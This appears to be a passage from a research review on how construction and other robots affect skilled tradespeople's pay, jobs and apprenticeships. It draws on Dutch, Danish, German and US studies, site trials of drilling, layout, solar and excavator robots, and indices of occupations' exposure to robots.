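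None of the three pay cuts in the fourth column is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But affected workers' pay fell 2 to 3 percent behind that of others in the same firm, and that gap is significant. The evidence that robots widened pay differences within firms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cut anyone's hourly pay.

Affected workers' hours also fell by about 3 percent, compared with about 1 percent for other workers, and their chance of still having a job fell by about 1.2 percentage points relative to others in the firm. Workers aged 55 and over did worse than younger ones. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so job losses could be larger in countries with weaker protection.

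Skilled trades don't fit clearly into either group. Acemoglu and colleagues cite machinists as workers who do routine tasks but also need judgement, so a machinist may count as affected under the first definition but not the second. An electrician with a drilling robot would lose one task to it and keep the others.

Robots also affected workers at rival firms. Acemoglu and colleagues studied workers whose own employers had no robots, and used earlier robot growth in South Korea and Taiwan to filter out the influence of Dutch demand. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose by one standard deviation, other firms' total hours fell by 6 percent. Yet hourly pay at those firms rose by about 3 percent for workers whose tasks robots can't do, probably because robot users were trying to hire the same people. Hourly pay for workers whose tasks robots can do fell about 4 percent relative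 to that group. By analogy, a contractor without a robot might have to pay more to keep its best electricians while it had less work for its helpers.

### Who leaves when a firm automates

Few firms import robots, but many pay for some kind of automation. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) used a Dutch survey of firms' spending on outside automation services, which can include warehouse systems and self-service checkouts as well as robots. They looked for years in which this spending, as a share of a firm's costs, was at least three times its usual level. Between 2000 and 2016, 10,422 of 35,567 firms had at least one such year. They used an event study to compare workers at these firms with similar workers elsewhere.

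The final version of *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025) found that people who had been with their employer for at least three years became more likely to leave after it automated. Their losses over five years added up to 9 percent of one year's earnings. For an American electrician on median pay, that would be about $5,700.

This average probably combines large losses for a few people with no losses for most. If one worker in ten lost 90 percent of a year's pay and the rest lost nothing, the average would also be 9 percent. Bessen and colleagues found that the losses came from days without work rather than lower daily pay, which fits this pattern. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost income, and older workers were more likely to retire early.

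*Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (BenefitsPRO, 2019) reports on an early draft of *Automatic Reaction*, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, in which 8.5 percent of long-serving workers and 7.2 percent of recent hires left within five years. These are presumably departures on top of normal turnover, since far more people than that change jobs in five years. Bessen, Goos and colleagues also compared automation with mass layoffs in that draft and concluded that automation displaces far fewer people, and more gradually.

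The losses were largest for older workers, people with a middle level of education and employees of smaller firms. The education finding is worrying for tradespeople because the middle level in the Netherlands includes most vocational qualifications, the usual route into a skilled trade. But it is uncertain. According to the 2020 draft, education records cover only a small part of the workforce, mostly younger and highly educated people. Tiedtke also points out that the two Dutch studies differ on whether people with low or middle levels of education lose most.

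The result for smaller firms is consistent with the Portuguese finding that small firms added hours after they automated, because a small firm can hire new people while some of its existing workers leave. It also has fewer other jobs to offer someone whose main task has been automated. A contractor with 200 employees can move a driller to another crew, which may be impossible for one with five.

The effects of automation may also depend on who owns the firm. Roesch (2024), in *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, also used Dutch records and found that 24 percent of workers left multinational companies after a jump in automation spending, while pay rose by 2 percent for those who stayed. At purely domestic firms, which most building contractors resemble more closely, 11 percent left, but pay fell by 1.4 percent for those who stayed, mainly among the less educated. Both kinds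 of firm hired fewer people afterwards.

Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Digital plans and tablets may therefore pose less risk to a firm's existing workers than machines that take over a task, even if a contractor buys both together.

### Changing jobs in Denmark and Germany

How much workers lose depends partly on whether they can move to work that the machine makes more valuable. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) studied Danish manufacturers from 1995 to 2015. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20 percent and their total wage bill by 8 percent, but they spent 20 percent less on production workers such as welders and assemblers.

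Suppose a firm's payroll was 100 million kroner, of which production workers received 40 million, roughly the average share among adopters. After adoption, the payroll would be 108 million, but production workers would receive 32 million. Everyone else would receive 76 million instead of 60 million.

Humlum then built a model of the Danish economy in which workers can change occupation. According to the model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8 percent but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 percent. The real wages of "tech workers" rose by 3.3 percent. This group includes skilled technicians as well as engineers and researchers, so a tradesperson could lose as a welder whom robots replace or gain as a technician who keeps them running.

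These national figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily people change jobs. In the model, production workers would have lost eight times as much if they had been unable to switch occupations. Older production workers bear most of the loss because their skills are more specialised and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning a new job. In the building trades, a 50-year-old carpenter who wanted to become an electrician would have to start again as an apprentice.

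Dauth and colleagues followed individual manufacturing workers in Germany, where factories in regions with more robots tended to keep their existing staff. They found that workers who stayed at their plant often moved into better-paid, less routine work there, and their earnings rose. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and didn't easily recover, so average earnings for all exposed workers hardly changed.

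The gap emerged between people who had been in similar jobs. Staying at the plant mattered more than having a degree, and workers with and without degrees fared about equally well on average. Plants may have kept the people who were most likely to advance anyway, in which case staying doesn't explain all of their gain.

Dauth and colleagues suggest that the young people who went to university instead of taking vocational training may end up better off, though the skilled trades would still have fewer recruits.

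### When experience loses its value

A new machine can raise demand for an occupation and still hurt its most experienced workers. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) studied this with US earnings records from 1978 to 2016. It compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. It classed a technology as labour-saving if the patent resembled the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if the patent resembled the non-routine ones.

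The table compares a highly exposed occupation, at the 90th percentile, with one at the median.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Newcomers' earnings compared with similar existing workers | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

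Labour-saving technology hurt existing workers of all ages and pay levels about equally. It raised the chance that a worker would lose a job and suffer a large drop in earnings by about 1.1 percentage points, from 17 percent. This increase accounts for roughly half of the average loss.

The last column shows that labour-augmenting technology led to more jobs and left average pay roughly unchanged, so it amplified the occupation as a whole. But people already in the job earned less. The top 5 percent of earners in an occupation and industry lost most, with their earnings falling by 4.6 percent, while workers on below-average pay for their job lost almost nothing. Workers aged 25 to 35 weren't affected.

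Kogan and colleagues explain that some skills are useful only with a particular generation of technology. For example, a machinist might earn more than others because of an exceptional feel for turning the handwheels. That skill is worth much less once the shop switches to computer control, even if the shop needs more machinists than before. A newcomer who has learned to program doesn't face this loss because they never earned extra for the older skill.

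The machinist illustrates the theory well but isn't typical of the data. Kogan and colleagues found these losses mainly among white-collar workers, in services and in jobs that depend on mental skills. For manual workers, they found clear harm only from labour-saving technology, and that harm wasn't concentrated among the experienced or the well paid. The Dutch and Danish studies are better evidence that older production workers are at particular risk, though they measure age, not skill. All of Kogan's estimates also concern inventions that could affect an occupation, whether or not a worker's employer bought them.

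### The apprenticeship problem

The simple work that robots could take over teaches apprentices the trade and helps to pay for their training. Suppose a contractor pays an apprentice $50,000 for 2,000 hours a year (all figures here are invented). The apprentice spends 1,000 hours on simple tasks, worth $40 an hour to the contractor, and 1,000 hours on supervised wiring, worth only $15 an hour because an electrician has to stop and teach. The apprentice's work is worth $55,000 in total, so the contractor gains $5,000.

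If a robot takes over half of the simple tasks and the apprentice spends that time on wiring, the apprentice's work is worth $42,500 (500 × 40 + 1,500 × 15), and the contractor loses $7,500 a year. Training would then make sense only if the apprentice accepted lower pay or was likely to stay after qualifying.

But the apprentice now gets 1,500 hours of wiring practice a year instead of 1,000, and could reach the same total in two-thirds of the time. Robots might therefore help apprentices qualify sooner if training programmes counted skills instead of hours. Apprentices who must complete a fixed number of hours might finish better trained but no sooner.

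*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows how recruitment could fall even if employers had no reason to avoid training. In their model, people must do junior work before they can do senior work. When robots do junior work more cheaply, junior pay falls, but senior pay rises because experienced workers have more junior work to build on.

Suppose a worker earns $34,600 a year for 20 years as a junior and $65,400 a year for 20 years as a senior, which matches the paper's assumed pay gap for the United States. If robots can do any junior task for 10 percent less, junior pay in the model falls to about $31,100 and senior pay rises to about $69,100. Total career earnings go up slightly, but the loss comes 20 years before the gain. At the paper's interest rate of 10 percent, which is close to the rate on a personal loan, the career is worth about 6.5 percent less to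 someone starting out. At 3 percent, it is worth about 2 percent less.

Fewer people therefore choose the career, and the supply of experienced workers eventually shrinks. Workers who are already senior when the robots arrive do best, because they get the higher pay without first having to accept the lower pay. The economy's long-run output falls unless the robots save enough money for the gain in productivity to outweigh the loss of experienced workers.

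Asriyan and colleagues tested these predictions on American industries from 1970 to 2020. They estimate that robots could do 21 percent of the tasks in jobs that need little experience and 6 percent of the tasks in jobs that need a lot. Among industries with the same overall exposure to robots, employment dropped by about 10 percent more after 1980 where that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among younger workers. Those industries' workforces also grew older, and their pay rose more steeply over a career.

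All of this fits the model, but other explanations are possible. An industry that shrinks for any reason usually hires fewer young people, so its workforce ages even without robots. The measure of exposure also relies on a language model's classification of which tasks robots can do, not on records of where firms used them. And most junior jobs in these industries are not apprenticeships.

There is little direct evidence from the building trades. Bessen and colleagues included 4,429 Dutch construction firms and found losses across the economy, but their records don't give workers' occupations. The construction firms spent only €451 per worker a year on automation, some of it possibly on office systems, compared with €1,076 in manufacturing. The closest evidence on apprentices is the small fall in apprenticeship qualifications among young workers in German regions with more robots, and that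 fall came mainly from factories.

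## Trials and working deployments on building sites

Trials on building sites can show which task a robot takes over, how many people still have to work with it and how much time they spend on set-up and corrections. But most of the figures come from contractors and suppliers with an interest in the robot's success.

### An early comparison of ten robots

Around 2021, graduate students at Stanford University and the University of Lima compared ten robots with the usual methods on 12 projects, using a procedure from a Stanford thesis, *A construction robot evaluation framework*. Contractors and robot companies supplied the data, and the students often had to estimate results instead of timing the work. The table shows six of the cases.

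| Robot and task | Project | Labour by hand | Labour with the robot | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaibot, ceiling drilling | Health centre, Phoenix | 1,840 hours | 437 hours | +6% |
| Canvas, drywall finishing | Commercial buildings, San Francisco Bay Area | 5 workers | 5–7 workers and an operator | −8% |
| CivDot, marking out the ground | Swimming complex, Copenhagen | 2 workers for 57 hours | 5.5 hours, mostly unattended | −84% |
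| TyBot, tying reinforcing steel | Bridge, Louisiana | 6 workers | 2 workers | −29% |
| Liftbot, raising scaffold parts | Scaffold tower, United States | 10 workers | 4 workers | −33% |
| SafeAI, driving a small loader | Apartment tower, Lima | 1 driver | 1 remote operator | +13% |

Costs fell with six of the ten robots and rose with four, for an average fall of 13 percent across all ten. Work finished 2.3 times as fast on average, but about 1.4 times as fast when CivDot's tenfold gain is excluded. CivDot's result is partly hypothetical, because the students calculated it for 600 points when the project needed only 267.

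A robot can save labour even if it works slowly. Liftbot took 78 percent longer than a human chain to move the same scaffold parts, but it needed so few people that it saved about 360 hours of work. The SafeAI loader was also slow, driving at 11 kilometres an hour while human drivers went at 20, but it saved no labour because each machine still had its own operator. TyBot tied steel much faster than the crew ahead of it could lay the bars, so on the bridge it would have worked only one or two days a week.

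### Drilling ceilings and floors

In Phoenix, the Jaibot cut the labour needed to drill 10,000 ceiling holes by 76 percent, but the job cost more than drilling by hand because the robot rented for $15,000 a month and labour cost only $30 an hour. The two methods would have cost the same at about $32.50 an hour, so the robot could easily save money in a city with higher wages.

The students assumed that workers would otherwise drill every hole, but the contractor, DPR, often sets anchor sockets in the concrete before it hardens, which would leave the robot only about 5 percent of the holes to drill. Late design decisions increase the need for drilling. Hensel Phelps' *Diverge Unveils New Technology to Facilitate Overhead Drilling* (2024) describes a laboratory project that needed about 3,000 drilled holes because designers settled the layout of a basement plant room only after the slab above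 it was in place.

The best measurements come from a Dubai skyscraper in September 2020. *Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations* (Xu, Holgate and colleagues, 2021) compared hand drilling with a Jaibot in a basement test, then used task reports to track the robot on four working floors. One of the paper's four authors worked for the contractor, ALEC, and another for Hilti.

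| | By hand, basement | Robot, basement | Robot, working floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per hole | 270 | 72 | 86.5 |
| Holes per day | 107 | 400 | 171 |
| Cost per hole | $1.60 | $1.70 | $4.00 |

The daily hand-drilling rate and the cost in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures. The cost assumes that the contractor paid about $680 a day in rental only for the nine days when the robot drilled. The paper also gives a faster time of 48 seconds for the basement test, but doesn't explain the difference.

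On the working floors, the robot was still about three times as fast as hand drilling while it was running, but it ran for an average of only 3.9 hours a day. Drawings needed approval, other trades were in the way, and the operator had to steer it around obstacles and sometimes hit them. About 6 percent of the holes failed, some because the drill hit reinforcing steel. The robot didn't detect differences between the real ceiling and the digital model, so people had to find them.

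A contractor's own pilot in Austin, Texas, produced a similar result. *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* (Clark, 2025) reports that one operator marked out and drilled 355 of 378 holes for electrical work in 12 working hours, or about two minutes a hole, again leaving about 6 percent of the planned holes undone. The robot needs no marks on the floor, so the crew could start before the ground slab was in place, which saved roughly two weeks. Clark gives no time or cost for doing the same holes by hand, so the labour saving is unknown.

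In Germany, robots from the supplier BauBot drilled nearly 9,000 holes in the walls of a motorway tunnel. Concrete Connect, apparently relaying the supplier's account, reports that the robots replaced a five-person crew. The net saving in labour depends on how many people ran the robots.

Manufacturers report much larger gains from drilling floors in data centres, where the holes are for anchoring server racks. *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that, according to the tool maker DEWALT and its partner August Robotics, four robots cut layout and drilling from eight or nine weeks to between seven and nine days. The companies also say the cost per hole fell from more than $60 to about $20. August Robotics' *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026), the announcement of the robot's commercial launch in July, claims that the robots saved a total of 190 weeks over 26 phases of data centre construction,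 or about seven weeks per phase.

Neither account gives crew sizes, so the weeks can't be converted into hours of work. The companies claim to have freed 21,000 hours of labour, and their robots had drilled 108,000 holes by January 2026. If both figures cover the same holes, the robots saved about 12 minutes per hole, close to the 11 minutes of hand labour per hole in Phoenix. At the old cost of $60 a hole, 12 minutes of work per hole would work out at $300 an hour, so that cost must include much more than the drillers' pay.

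### From one task to a whole project

A large time saving on one task can be a small saving for the crew. If drilling takes up a share s of a crew's hours and a robot does it k times as fast with an operator always present, then

share of the crew's hours saved = s × (1 − 1/k)

If drilling takes up 10 percent of an electrical crew's hours, a robot that drills four times as fast saves 7.5 percent of the crew's total hours (0.10 × 0.75). Even a robot that needed no attention could save only 10 percent.

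The 10 percent is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published how much of their time electricians spend drilling. The closest study is *Analyzing electrical installation labor productivity through work sampling* (Hajikazemi, Andersen and Langlo, 2017), in which observers recorded what electricians were doing every minute for about four days on each of eight Norwegian projects (seven buildings and a ship). Direct installation work, which includes fixing conduit, laying cable and connecting equipment, took 55 percent of the time. If drilling took 10 percent, it would make up nearly a fifth of direct installation work. That share is plausible for offices with many ceiling fixings but probably too high for houses.

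The next table applies some of the experience from Dubai and Austin to a project with 10,000 hours of electrical work, 1,000 of them spent drilling. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

| Situation | Hours spent on drilling | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 1,000 | – |
| Robot four times as fast, operator always present | 250 | 7.5% |
| Crew redrills 6% of the holes by hand | 310 | 6.9% |
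| Robot runs 3.86 hours of the operator's eight-hour day | 578 | 4.2% |
| Someone spends 50 hours preparing files and reference points (invented) | 628 | 3.7% |

The operator's waiting time makes the biggest difference. An electrician who could wire nearby while the robot stood idle would recover much of it, but an operator from the robot company wouldn't.

If the robot saves 3.7 percent of hours, customers would have to order about 3.9 percent more electrical work to keep total hours the same. If labour makes up half the price of the work and the robot is free, the price falls by only about 1.9 percent, so the elasticity of demand would have to be about 2. Renting the robot would reduce the price cut, so the elasticity would have to be higher. In Phoenix, and on the working floors in Dubai, the robot made drilling more expensive, so customers would have no lower price to respond to.

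Drilling robots may still be worth their cost if they save time. The owner of a data centre could earn a lot from opening seven weeks early, which may be why robots are spreading first on data centre sites. But drilling the holes sooner brings the opening forward only if other crews were waiting for the holes.

### Floor layout, drywall and bricklaying

Layout robots print the positions of walls and fittings on the floor, which crews otherwise measure and mark by hand. The software company BuildOps describes a project on which one worker used HP's SitePrint robot to lay out drywall in 44 hours. The work cost $20,478, or 61 percent less than the usual method, saving the contractor or its customer nearly $32,000. Robot rental and usage fees made up $17,202 of the cost, or 84 percent, and the worker's labor made up about $3,300.

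Reading plans and working out where each wall goes takes more expertise than drilling. Under Autor and Thompson's model, a layout robot could therefore lower pay, although someone still has to set it up and notice when the plans don't fit the building.

Canvas makes a robot that sprays joint filler onto drywall and sands it smooth. In the students' comparison, it halved finishing time, partly because its filler dried faster. Finishers may work elsewhere while filler dries, so their hours may not have halved. The robot's finish was smoother than an ordinary one and cost about the same, but the robot wasted 1.5 times as much material. Canvas worked as a subcontractor and employed union finishers, so the work stayed within the trade, though the conventional contractor's crew might have lost it.

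Little usable data exists on bricklaying robots. Ang, Sankaran and Liu (2024), in *Sociotechnical considerations on developing human robot teaming solutions for construction*, compare two machines. The Hadrian X builds walls itself. Its Australian maker first offered it to house builders, found limited interest, and switched to selling finished walls as a service. The MULE, an American lifting arm, takes the weight of a block while a mason places it. Ang and colleagues judge that the MULE has a stronger market position because it fits the way masons already work, but they give no output or crew figures for either machine.

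### Solar panels

Solar farms suit robots better than most building sites because crews repeat the same few movements thousands of times in open fields. The electrical contractor Rosendin worked with an engineering company to develop a set of three robots. Two carry pallets of panels, and the third lifts each panel to within half an inch of its final position. Two workers then guide the panel into place, fasten it and connect the wiring.

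Devine, in *New Robots Increase Safety and Productivity on Solar Projects*, reports figures from the Rosendin executive who had the idea for the robots:

| | By hand | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 3–4 people | 2 people |
| Panels per day | 100–120 | 350–400 |
| Panels per person per day | 25–40 | 175–200 |

By these figures, each worker installs four to eight times as many panels as by hand. The figures may leave out some labour, since an operator has to position the robotic arm before it starts and someone has to load and maintain the machines. With a third person in the crew, each worker would install 117 to 133 panels, still about three times the hand rate or more.

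Handling panels is also a large part of the job. If it takes up half of the crew's hours (an invented share), a four- to eightfold gain would save roughly 40 percent of their total hours, compared with 7.5 percent for the drilling robot. Solar developers would have to order about two-thirds more work to keep hours the same. Much of the time saved would have been spent carrying panels that weigh up to 100 pounds, so labourers would probably lose more hours than the electricians who make the connections.

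Reports on the larger deployments now under way give less information about labour. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026) reports, from Gritt's announcement, that the energy contractor MasTec agreed in November 2026 to use the startup's robotic attachments on its renewable energy projects. The engineering company Burns & McDonnell had already spent a year evaluating Gritt's system at several solar sites, according to PV Tech's *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction*. Gritt claims a fourfold gain in efficiency with no added labour, according to the company directory Causeartist. The claim comes without a crew size or starting rate, so readers cannot check it or convert it into hours per panel.

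Amazon, which buys power from solar farms, says that the energy company AES's robot Maximo can cut solar installation time and cost by up to 50 percent. Blattner, another large contractor, plans to use dozens of Built Robotics machines over three years for jobs such as driving piles and digging trenches, according to NA Clean Energy's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction*.

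### Switching on electrical panels from a distance

Some robots protect electricians while replacing little of their labour. Switching on a large electrical system for the first time can cause an arc flash, an explosive discharge that can kill someone standing at the panel. *Robots at the Breaker Panel Are Tackling Arc Flash Head-on* (Christman, 2026) describes a robot from Hardhat Robotics that flips the breaker while an electrician controls the robot from a safer place. The first of these robots are now appearing on data centre sites.

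The electrician still plans the procedure, checks that the circuits are safe and decides when to switch. Flipping the breaker takes moments, so having a machine do it saves almost no labour. Christman, who writes from an electrical contractor's point of view, gives no figures for output or crew size. The benefit is fewer injuries, which could keep experienced electricians in the trade longer.

Christman expects the robots to move into inspection and testing as they improve. That would affect jobs more, because testing takes up a noticeable part of the working day. Hajikazemi and colleagues found that electricians spent 4 percent of their day testing, measuring and adjusting equipment.

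### Excavators with empty cabs

For years, the most successful site robots were small machines that repeated one task, but *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that heavy equipment is now catching up. The most advanced examples are excavators that Bedrock Robotics has fitted with cameras, laser sensors and software.

Bedrock first tested its autonomous excavators under supervision. On a factory site in Phoenix, the excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth into trucks driven by people, using the same routine as human operators (Equipment World, *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*). In August 2026, after about a year of such tests, the company removed the operator from the cab. Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction were among the first users (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully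 autonomous excavators on jobsites*).

Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, reports that a site manager sets the initial plan and the excavator clears earth and makes rough cuts by itself. If it stops making progress, it alerts Bedrock's staff, who have a procedure for handling this. More precise digging and coordinated groups of excavators, bulldozers and trucks are mostly still to come.

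This is the clearest case of a machine taking over a skilled worker's main task. Bedrock says that an excavator takes five years or more to master, about as long as an electrical apprenticeship. A Sundt manager told ENR that several experienced operators help train the system by demonstrating the same task, so that the software can combine their knowledge into "one operator". The operators are paid once for the demonstrations, but the software can use the result on every machine.

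Operators could still gain if contractors moved them to difficult digging near pipes or foundations. Ang and colleagues report that this happened in Australia with robotic excavators from Built Robotics, which also created a new job, the robotic equipment operator. But neither they nor Bedrock give the number of operators before and after the machines were introduced. Bedrock's customers haven't published how much earth the empty-cab machines move per hour or what they cost, so it isn't yet clear whether the machines make digging cheap enough to increase demand.

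### Who directs the robots

The number of robots each person minds matters as much as the robots' speed, just as it does for machinists who mind several machine tools. The table groups the best-documented cases by who directs the robot.

| Who directs it | Deployment | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tradesperson | Remote switching, data centres | One robot and one electrician |
| Tradesperson | Canvas, drywall finishing | 1–2 per operator |
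| Another worker | Jaibot, Dubai | 1 per Hilti operator |
| Another worker | SafeAI loader, Lima | 1 per remote operator |
| Another worker | Obayashi material carriers, Japan | 2 per operator |
| No operator during normal running | Rosendin solar robots, Texas | 3 per two-person installation crew |
| No operator during normal running | DEWALT floor drills, data centres | Groups of 4, staff not reported |
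| No operator during normal running | Bedrock excavators, Texas and Nevada | Not reported |

The Austin Jaibot also had one operator, but Clark doesn't mention that person's trade. The Canvas robot needed its operator's attention for 30 percent of the time it ran, so in theory one person could run three robots. The documented crews had one or two, and the students found that most site robots still needed someone nearby for each machine.

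None of these cases shows an electrician or carpenter running a large fleet. Where one person looks after several robots, that person often works for the supplier or in a newly created job. Gritt Robotics, for example, advertised for an on-site lead to fit its robots into the contractor's schedule and run them alongside human crews. The company sought experience in construction management and heavy machinery such as pile drivers, according to a copy of the advertisement on a job board.

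In Dubai, the new work was also divided among several groups. A subcontractor's modellers prepared the drilling file, surveyors helped set reference points, and Hilti's staff ran the robot. Xu and colleagues surveyed eight people from ALEC and Hilti, mostly operators, modellers and managers. The respondents didn't expect robots to affect their own job prospects much, but the work that disappeared was the manual drillers'.

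### What the trials leave out

No trial on these sites randomly assigned work to either robots or ordinary crews, or compared a robot project with a closely matched project without one. The trials usually compared robots with an estimate or a short demonstration, and companies are more likely to publicise a pilot that went well.

A fair test would often be easy to arrange. The four floors in Dubai had similar numbers of planned holes (864, 872, 872 and 880), so ALEC could have drawn lots to decide which two to drill by hand. It could then have measured how much labour the robot saved by recording every paid hour on all four floors, including time spent waiting, moving the robot and redrilling. One tower would still be a small sample, but several contractors could repeat the test and combine their results.

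There are no published figures on pay or hiring from any of the deployments. A contractor could produce them by comparing crews' wages, apprentice numbers and the trades of its robot operators before and after a year with the machines.

There is also almost no evidence on small contractors. Most of the known users are large general contractors, national solar builders and their suppliers. According to *A construction robot evaluation framework*, construction companies take up to ten months to assess a promising robot, and a five-person firm could hardly spare that much time. A useful trial for such a firm would cover short rentals on ordinary jobs, including delivery, training and the hours when the robot had nothing to drill.

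## Exposure indices, surveys and estimates of labour shortage

Trials on building sites cover only a few tasks. Researchers compare all occupations at once using exposure indices, which rate how closely each job matches what a machine can do. Industry groups also survey contractors and estimate future shortages of tradespeople. None of these methods directly measures whether robots raise or lower demand for a trade.

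### How an exposure index works

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, rated 774 US occupations in three steps:

1. They used a language model to draw up a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. The list includes grasping objects, moving over rough ground and planning a route.
2. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity and written comprehension. The abilities come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each rating runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and an ability's 16 ratings add up to its relatedness to robotics, R.
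3. For each occupation, they averaged R across the abilities, with more weight on those that O*NET rates as important to the job and needed at a high level.

In symbols:

occupation's score = sum of (R × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)

Manual dexterity has an R of 7.00 and written comprehension an R of 1.06. As an invented example, suppose these were the only two abilities, each weighted by its importance times its level. An electrician with weights of 0.4 for dexterity and 0.3 for written comprehension would score (7.00 × 0.4 + 1.06 × 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or about 4.5. A clerk with weights of 0.1 and 0.6 would score about 1.9. Sartor and colleagues then expressed each occupation's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

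Construction and extraction, a job family that includes mining, had the highest score of 22 families on an index of exposure to robots, at 1.12 standard deviations above average. It scored 1.33 below average on a similar index for language models, the lowest of any family. Production work, which includes machinists, scored 0.98 on the robot index, and installation and repair scored 0.92.

The paper lists only the 20 most exposed and 20 least exposed occupations, and electricians, carpenters and machinists are in neither group. The construction jobs among the 20 most exposed all involve operating heavy machinery, such as pile drivers and pavers. These operators share a job family with electricians but do very different work, so the family's average may be a poor estimate of an electrician's exposure.

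### What the ranking can and can't show

Construction ranks first mainly because it is physical work. Sartor and colleagues built a second index that ignored robot capabilities and gave one point to each of 19 physical and movement abilities and zero to the rest. Its ranking of occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original. The robot index can look odd where the two differ. For example, it places airline pilots among the 20 most exposed occupations, partly because flying depends on spatial orientation, the ability with the highest R.

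The ranking is stable, since a second language model produced almost the same one. The level of exposure is less certain. Seven people rated 50 of the 832 pairs of capabilities and abilities. They ranked the pairs in a similar order to the model, but usually rated the connection as closer. Sartor and colleagues therefore advise using the index only as a ranking, and as an upper limit on where robots could affect work. The index does not account for what today's robots can do, what they cost or what regulations allow.

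They also state that the index can't distinguish robots that help workers from robots that replace them. For example, the ability to notice that something is wrong has an R of 7.80, higher than manual dexterity, so it raises an occupation's exposure. Yet an electrician in charge of several drilling robots would need that ability. The index also treats each capability separately, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once, such as feeding cable through a crowded ceiling while standing on a ladder.

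Another index gives almost the opposite ranking. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on features that make them hard for machines, such as tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. Construction and maintenance were among the least exposed. The two indices can both be right, because Schaal's measures how hard the work is to automate, while Sartor's measures how relevant robots would be if they worked well.

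Low exposure to language models doesn't apply to every part of a tradesperson's job either. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, notes that software can take over paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work. For a small contractor, that could mean fewer evenings spent on quotes and invoices. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* adds a score for how well AI complements each building-related job, in an attempt to separate help from replacement. Neither publication covers robots in any detail.

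### What robots can already do

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic assessed whether robots have already been shown doing each physical task. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which account for 34 percent of all working hours. Robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. A task can count if a robot does it on an assembly line designed for robots, even if no robot could do it in a half-finished building.

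The Anthropic index and Sartor's have a correlation of 0.78 across occupations, but they seem to differ on repair work. Sartor and colleagues place installation and repair well above average, while Anthropic finds that robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled settings. Repair scores higher on Sartor's index of abilities because it depends heavily on hands and eyes, and lower on Anthropic's index of demonstrations because robots still lack much of the necessary dexterity. For an electrician who mostly repairs old houses, Anthropic's index is a better guide to the next few years.

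Anthropic also estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. That rate is about 3 percent a year, according to a Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), so robots would cost about 70 percent less after 40 years.

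The same report gives welding as an example. A robot can weld, but someone or something also has to move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. A contractor who automates only the welding and keeps the welder for the other tasks avoids the cost of automating them. In Phoenix, where people did everything except the drilling, the ceiling-drilling robot cost only 6 percent more than drilling by hand. The 0.3 percent figure may therefore understate how often a robot pays for itself when a tradesperson works with it.

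Over the past 50 years, pay and employment fell further in the jobs that Anthropic now rates as more exposed. Robots are not necessarily the cause, because workers in these jobs are more likely to be men with less education and lower pay, a group that import competition and the decline of unions also affected.

Neither index measures how reliably robots work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews robots that operate without human control and rates them on specific tasks. The table gives four of these ratings. The last column is only a rough analogy and isn't part of the review.

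| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Similar work on a building site |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place varied items | In commercial use | Unloading boxed materials |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot projects | Delivering materials to each floor |
| Connect cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in the lab | Wiring a crowded panel |
| Assemble unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | Early research | Fitting cabinets |

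Robots did best where the surroundings were controlled or small errors didn't matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. This may help explain why excavators can now make rough cuts with no one in the cab, while no robot wires a building. In one laboratory test, a robot inserted rigid connectors such as HDMI plugs successfully every time, but took 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots connect them with 99 percent reliability, but on battery packs in a factory.

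Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and argued that long working days can make up for this. A robot that is four times slower but runs for 20 hours does as much work as a person does in five hours. Such long days may be possible in a warehouse, but on the working floors in Dubai the drilling robot ran for an average of only 3.9 hours a day.

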